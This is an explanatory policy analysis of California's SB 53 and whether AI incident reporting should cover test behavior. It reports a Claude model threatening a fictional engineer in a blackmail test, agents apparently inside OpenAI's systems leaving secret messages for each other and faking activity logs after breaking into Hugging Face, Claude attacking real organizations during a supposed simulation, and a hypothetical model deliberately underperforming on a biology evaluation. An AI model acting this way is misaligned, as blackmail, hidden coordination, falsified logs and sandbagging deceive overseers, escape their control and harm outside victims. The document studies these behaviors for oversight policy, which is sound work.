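Several other recommendations would give the state or outsiders access to test findings that developers do not have to report as incidents. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, whereas SB 53 requires transparency reports only when a company releases a model. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they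 examine.

The report also recommends extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. This would restore the contractor coverage that SB 53 lost in September 2025. It would help the people most likely to see a model misbehave in a test, including one that the exclusion exempts.

California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026. Newsom will leave office before they can pass them, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Becerra has not said publicly whether full reporting includes behavior that testers set out to produce.

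## Arguments for and against reporting behavior in tests

Whether "full incident reporting" should include behavior in tests depends partly on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes between learning, which helps companies avoid repeating a failure, and accountability, which makes a company answer for harm it has caused. Few of the reporting systems it reviews in other industries serve both purposes, because the two tend to require opposite designs. A company that expects a fine, for example, has a reason to report as little as it can. Some of the disagreement over reporting behavior in tests is about which purpose should come first.

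### Arguments for leaving tests out

A duty to report elicited behavior could discourage developers from running their hardest tests. Arnold and Llerena see the same incentive in California's summaries of internal-use risk, where a company can disclose less by assessing less. A developer can't stop customers from finding faults after release, but it can avoid learning how its model behaves under pressure by not running those tests.

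This danger is smaller where testing is compulsory. The EU Code commits its signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation, so a signatory that stopped would breach the Code. Developers also run these tests for their own benefit. Anthropic's blackmail test led the company to discover a gap in its training, and Anthropic published the result, which was surely more embarrassing than a confidential report to a state office would have been.

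Evidence from data breaches suggests that reporting duties can improve how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But AI developers might respond differently, because running a test, unlike having a breach, is a choice.

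Another objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could use. Bommasani and colleagues advise California to start with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise". Tests could make this worse, since testers can repeat a scenario as often as they like. Claude Opus 4 threatened the fictional engineer in 84% of runs, so 1,000 runs would produce about 840 reports if each threat counted separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants reporting rules to separate reportable incidents from less severe events and early warning signs, though it accepts that the lesser events can matter for safety.

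A regulator could avoid most of this noise by asking for one report per finding, including the number of runs, instead of one report per run. California's current problem is too few reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed, according to Mission Local. There are also so few frontier developers that the state could read many more reports before noise became its main problem.

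A scripted scenario may reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic made this point about its blackmail test, and Lynch and colleagues made it about their simulations. A regulator that recorded such results as incidents could mistake test behavior for real-world events.

Wei and Heim call a fault in a system an "issue" and reserve "incident" for an event that caused harm or could have done so. By these definitions the blackmail result was an issue, because nobody could have been hurt. That is a good reason to keep it out of incident reports, but the result still deserved attention. In similar circumstances, a different agent later published an attack on a real software maintainer. Wei and Heim note that only outside experts or red-teamers may be able to discover some issues, and that these issues may need their own reporting channel.

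Supporters of the exclusion can also point out that regulators receive test results by other routes. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53's framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers might satisfy some reporting requirements by running verifiable tests before release and publishing a summary of the results. Companies would then have less reason to cut back on testing, because it would spare them some reporting.

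Compliance is hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 includes no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The other routes are also slow. A summary that arrives three months later may be good enough for a result from a staged test, which seldom calls for an urgent response, but it is of little use when a model has broken into someone's server.

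### Arguments for including them

Developers often first see dangerous behavior in tests. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so. If developers must report only after someone is hurt, the state may learn of a tendency months after the developer did. An earlier report would give officials time to ask other developers whether their models do the same.

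One argument against reporting test behavior is that an early warning sign may never lead to harm. Bommasani and colleagues value incident reports because they reveal harms that arise in practice, including ones nobody predicted. A test result is closer to a prediction, and the developer may fix the fault before anyone outside the company uses the model. This objection is weaker if the company's own staff already use the model, since an internal agent can do damage even if it is never sold.

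SB 53 also leaves the developer to decide what a test was "designed to elicit". Wei and Heim describe how companies in other industries have used unclear rules and exceptions. When the US road safety regulator's requirements for documents about defects were vague, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

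Their example from data breach law is even closer to the evaluation exclusion. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules, sensibly, since a thief can't read the data without the key. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The evaluation exclusion also makes sense for a staged test of deception, but a developer could stretch it to cover tests in which the behavior was a surprise.

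The Hugging Face case shows how much the state depends on evidence that the developer holds. California's emergency office testified on August 10 that the intrusion had not met the reporting threshold. The research groups METR and Redwood Research did not publish the results of their investigation, which OpenAI had allowed, until later that month. According to Mission Local, they found that agents inside OpenAI's systems had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. A faked log is good evidence that a model deceived its developer, as the deception category requires. OpenAI had restricted the investigators to 18 days of activity, and they had agreed not to examine how effectively it investigated the incident.

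Defenders of the current rule can answer that many regulations rely on companies to classify their own conduct first. A developer that wrongly claimed the exclusion would risk a penalty, and an employee could expose it. But the penalty deters only if someone outside the company finds out, and its $1 million maximum is small for the largest developers.

Some tests harm people who never agreed to take part. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. KQED notes that California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but no similar rule requires the developer of the attacking model to disclose its role. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it, as Hugging Face didn't at first, can't ask the developer for its logs or find out whether the agents are still active.

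A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Other laws can already apply to break-ins. In November, for example, California's Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. That is a fair reason not to turn SB 53 into a general law on hacking. But a victim can use these other laws only after someone has identified the culprit, which a report from the developer would often do.

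Without a duty to report, nobody can count the events that companies keep to themselves. KQED warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and other developers did not mean their models had never escaped. Within two months, Meta and Google both disclosed such cases.

Even under a legal duty to report, the number of reports can differ greatly from the number of events. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Definitions are also a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed framework for frontier AI, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control. It compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still had no settled definition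 of a reportable incident. If each company defines loss of control for itself, OpenAI's count of more than 80 and a competitor's count of zero could result from similar events. Even a rough definition would help if every developer had to use the same one.

### Evaluation awareness

Both sides assume that test results are informative. The results are harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or changing its behavior, but the developer may be unable to tell whether either happened.

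If a model threatens someone in a staged scenario after guessing that the person is fictional, it may be playing the part the testers seem to want. That would make the result weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real person, which supports the exclusion.

A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, in which case the developer learns little and has nothing to report. This weakens the argument that tests reveal dangers early. It also makes trends hard to interpret, because a fall in reported deceptions could mean that models have become more honest or better at recognizing tests.

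Unstaged misbehavior may be better evidence than staged misbehavior, because tasks such as repairing software or helping with a researcher's statistics probably contain fewer signs of an alignment test. That is a reason to require reports of unstaged misbehavior even if the law exempts staged scenarios.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and August, Claude attacked real organizations during what was supposed to be a simulation. A model that believes its targets are fictional may be less careful with them. The developer could reasonably cite that belief as evidence about the model's motives, but the belief doesn't reduce the damage to the victim.

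Testers can make their scenarios harder for a model to recognize as tests by making them more realistic, for example by using live websites instead of copies. But live websites also give the model a way to harm outsiders. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, which protected outsiders but may have made some tests easier to recognize. If developers go back to realistic tests, the case for reporting effects on outsiders becomes stronger.

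SB 53's exclusion depends on what the testers designed the test to elicit, so whether the model suspects it is being tested is irrelevant to the exclusion. That suspicion could matter to the rest of the deception category, however. Suppose a model realizes that its developer is measuring its knowledge of dangerous biology and deliberately answers badly, misleading the developer about how dangerous it is. On the narrow reading, the exclusion would not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure knowledge rather than elicit deception. The hidden knowledge might also show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The developer could then have to report the event if it noticed, but deliberate failure is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure.

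Any rule that required reports from tests would work better if developers also had to record whether the model had remarked that the scenario might be a test. Officials could then treat a threat that followed such a remark differently from one that appeared serious.

### Near misses in aviation and rail

People who want AI companies to report near misses often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up in 1975. The FAA chose NASA to run it because NASA, unlike the FAA, does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

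The US railroad regulator copied the idea in its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA also runs. Few railroads joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. The comparison below uses Wei and Heim's account.

| | Aviation | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| What people report | Safety incidents and hazards, including near misses | Close calls |
| Who receives the reports | NASA | NASA |
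| Protection | Reports without identifying details; limits on their use in enforcement | Confidentiality, on the aviation model |
| Measured results | More than 2 million reports since 1975 | 23 of 800 railroad companies taking part |

The aviation figure works out to roughly 40,000 reports a year. This shows that people use the system, but not how many accidents the reports prevented. Wei and Heim credit the system with regular warnings about hazards and with information unavailable from other sources.

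The rail program had the same operator as aviation's and a similar design, so a promise of confidentiality is evidently not enough to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim attribute part of aviation's success to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early. They doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily, because the companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models. Labor unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A close relationship between developers and the government could also lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

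Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If unplanned escapes by AI models follow a similar pattern, SB 53's harm conditions exclude most of the available evidence. These ratios don't apply to staged tests, though, because testers decide how many failures to produce.

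Aviation is a weaker precedent for compulsory reports of near misses. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, but NASA's system for reporting near misses is voluntary. Wei and Heim describe a similar split in most of the industries they cover, where reporting serious harm is mandatory and reporting near misses tends to be voluntary. They also find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it hurt no one. An AI law that fined developers for failing to report harmless escapes would go further than the rules in most of these industries. However, aviation's voluntary system works in an industry that is far more willing to share information than the AI industry is.

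### Middle positions

California could add a confidential channel for near misses without changing its definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 already encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, and the legislature could also encourage them to report harmless escapes and surprising test results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes more broadly that developers report safety information to trusted actors in government and industry.

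California's emergency office is reasonably well placed to run such a channel because, like NASA, it cannot fine the companies that report to it. New York's office belongs to a regulator, which may make companies more guarded. But California's protections are weaker than aviation's, because SB 53 allows the office to share incident reports with other parts of government. A developer might therefore fear that a candid account would end up in a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that safe harbors, which give those who report some legal protection, could reduce underreporting.

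Experience in rail suggests that a voluntary channel would not reach a company that prefers to say nothing. Accepting reports from individuals could address this. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians. A similar program for AI could take reports from engineers and outside red-teamers, whether or not their companies had joined.

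Another compromise would base the duty to report on what a model does outside the sandbox. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes immediate escalation between countries, before anyone has confirmed harm, when a developer loses control of a model, when a model's weights leave the developer's systems, or when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reason is that there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole danger. The proposal also covers near misses that reveal poorly controlled risks at other developers or in other countries.

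A state could adopt a simpler rule that requires a report whenever a model takes an unauthorized action on an outside system, regardless of the test's purpose or whether anyone was hurt. Developers could often tell from their network records whether this had happened. They would not have to establish that the model had deceived anyone or estimate how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

This rule would require developers to report the Hugging Face intrusion but not the blackmail test. In the software repair example, the developer would have to report the unauthorized download. If testers instead planted a reason to tamper with the log and the model stayed inside the sandbox, the developer would have nothing to report. The false police tip would be a harder case, because Anthropic had not told Claude to leave web forms alone.

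This rule would cover even a model that briefly loaded one forbidden web page, so lawmakers would need to set a minimum level of seriousness, such as bypassing a security control or submitting false information. It would also miss deception that stays inside the company, such as an agent disabling its developer's monitoring, which may be more alarming than downloading a public file. The rule would therefore work better as an addition to SB 53's deception category than as a replacement for it.

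Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, takes no firm position on this choice in its summary beyond calling for the government to receive sufficient information on serious incidents. It lists unauthorized access to external databases among the risks that have become "serious, documented concerns", which suggests a wider view of what matters than SB 53's requirement of death or injury. But it also expects governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, which is closer to requiring harm.

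The study describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence to inform later policy. An unplanned escape in a test can provide evidence as useful as an accident after release, which is a reason to report at least some of what happens in tests. This reason applies less clearly to staged results, which developers can describe in their risk assessments.

The study also identifies triage, or sorting reports by urgency, as an early design choice that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Good triage would make wider reporting more practical. The emergency office could respond the same day to a report of a model active on an outside network and keep a contained test result for its yearly summary, but it would need staff who could tell the difference. Bommasani and colleagues warn that reviewing reports requires sustained staffing and funding, and they cite an estimate in the billions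 of dollars for ten years of mandatory cyber-incident reporting to the federal government. A system for a few frontier developers should cost far less, but the state would still have to pay for expertise before the first urgent report arrived.
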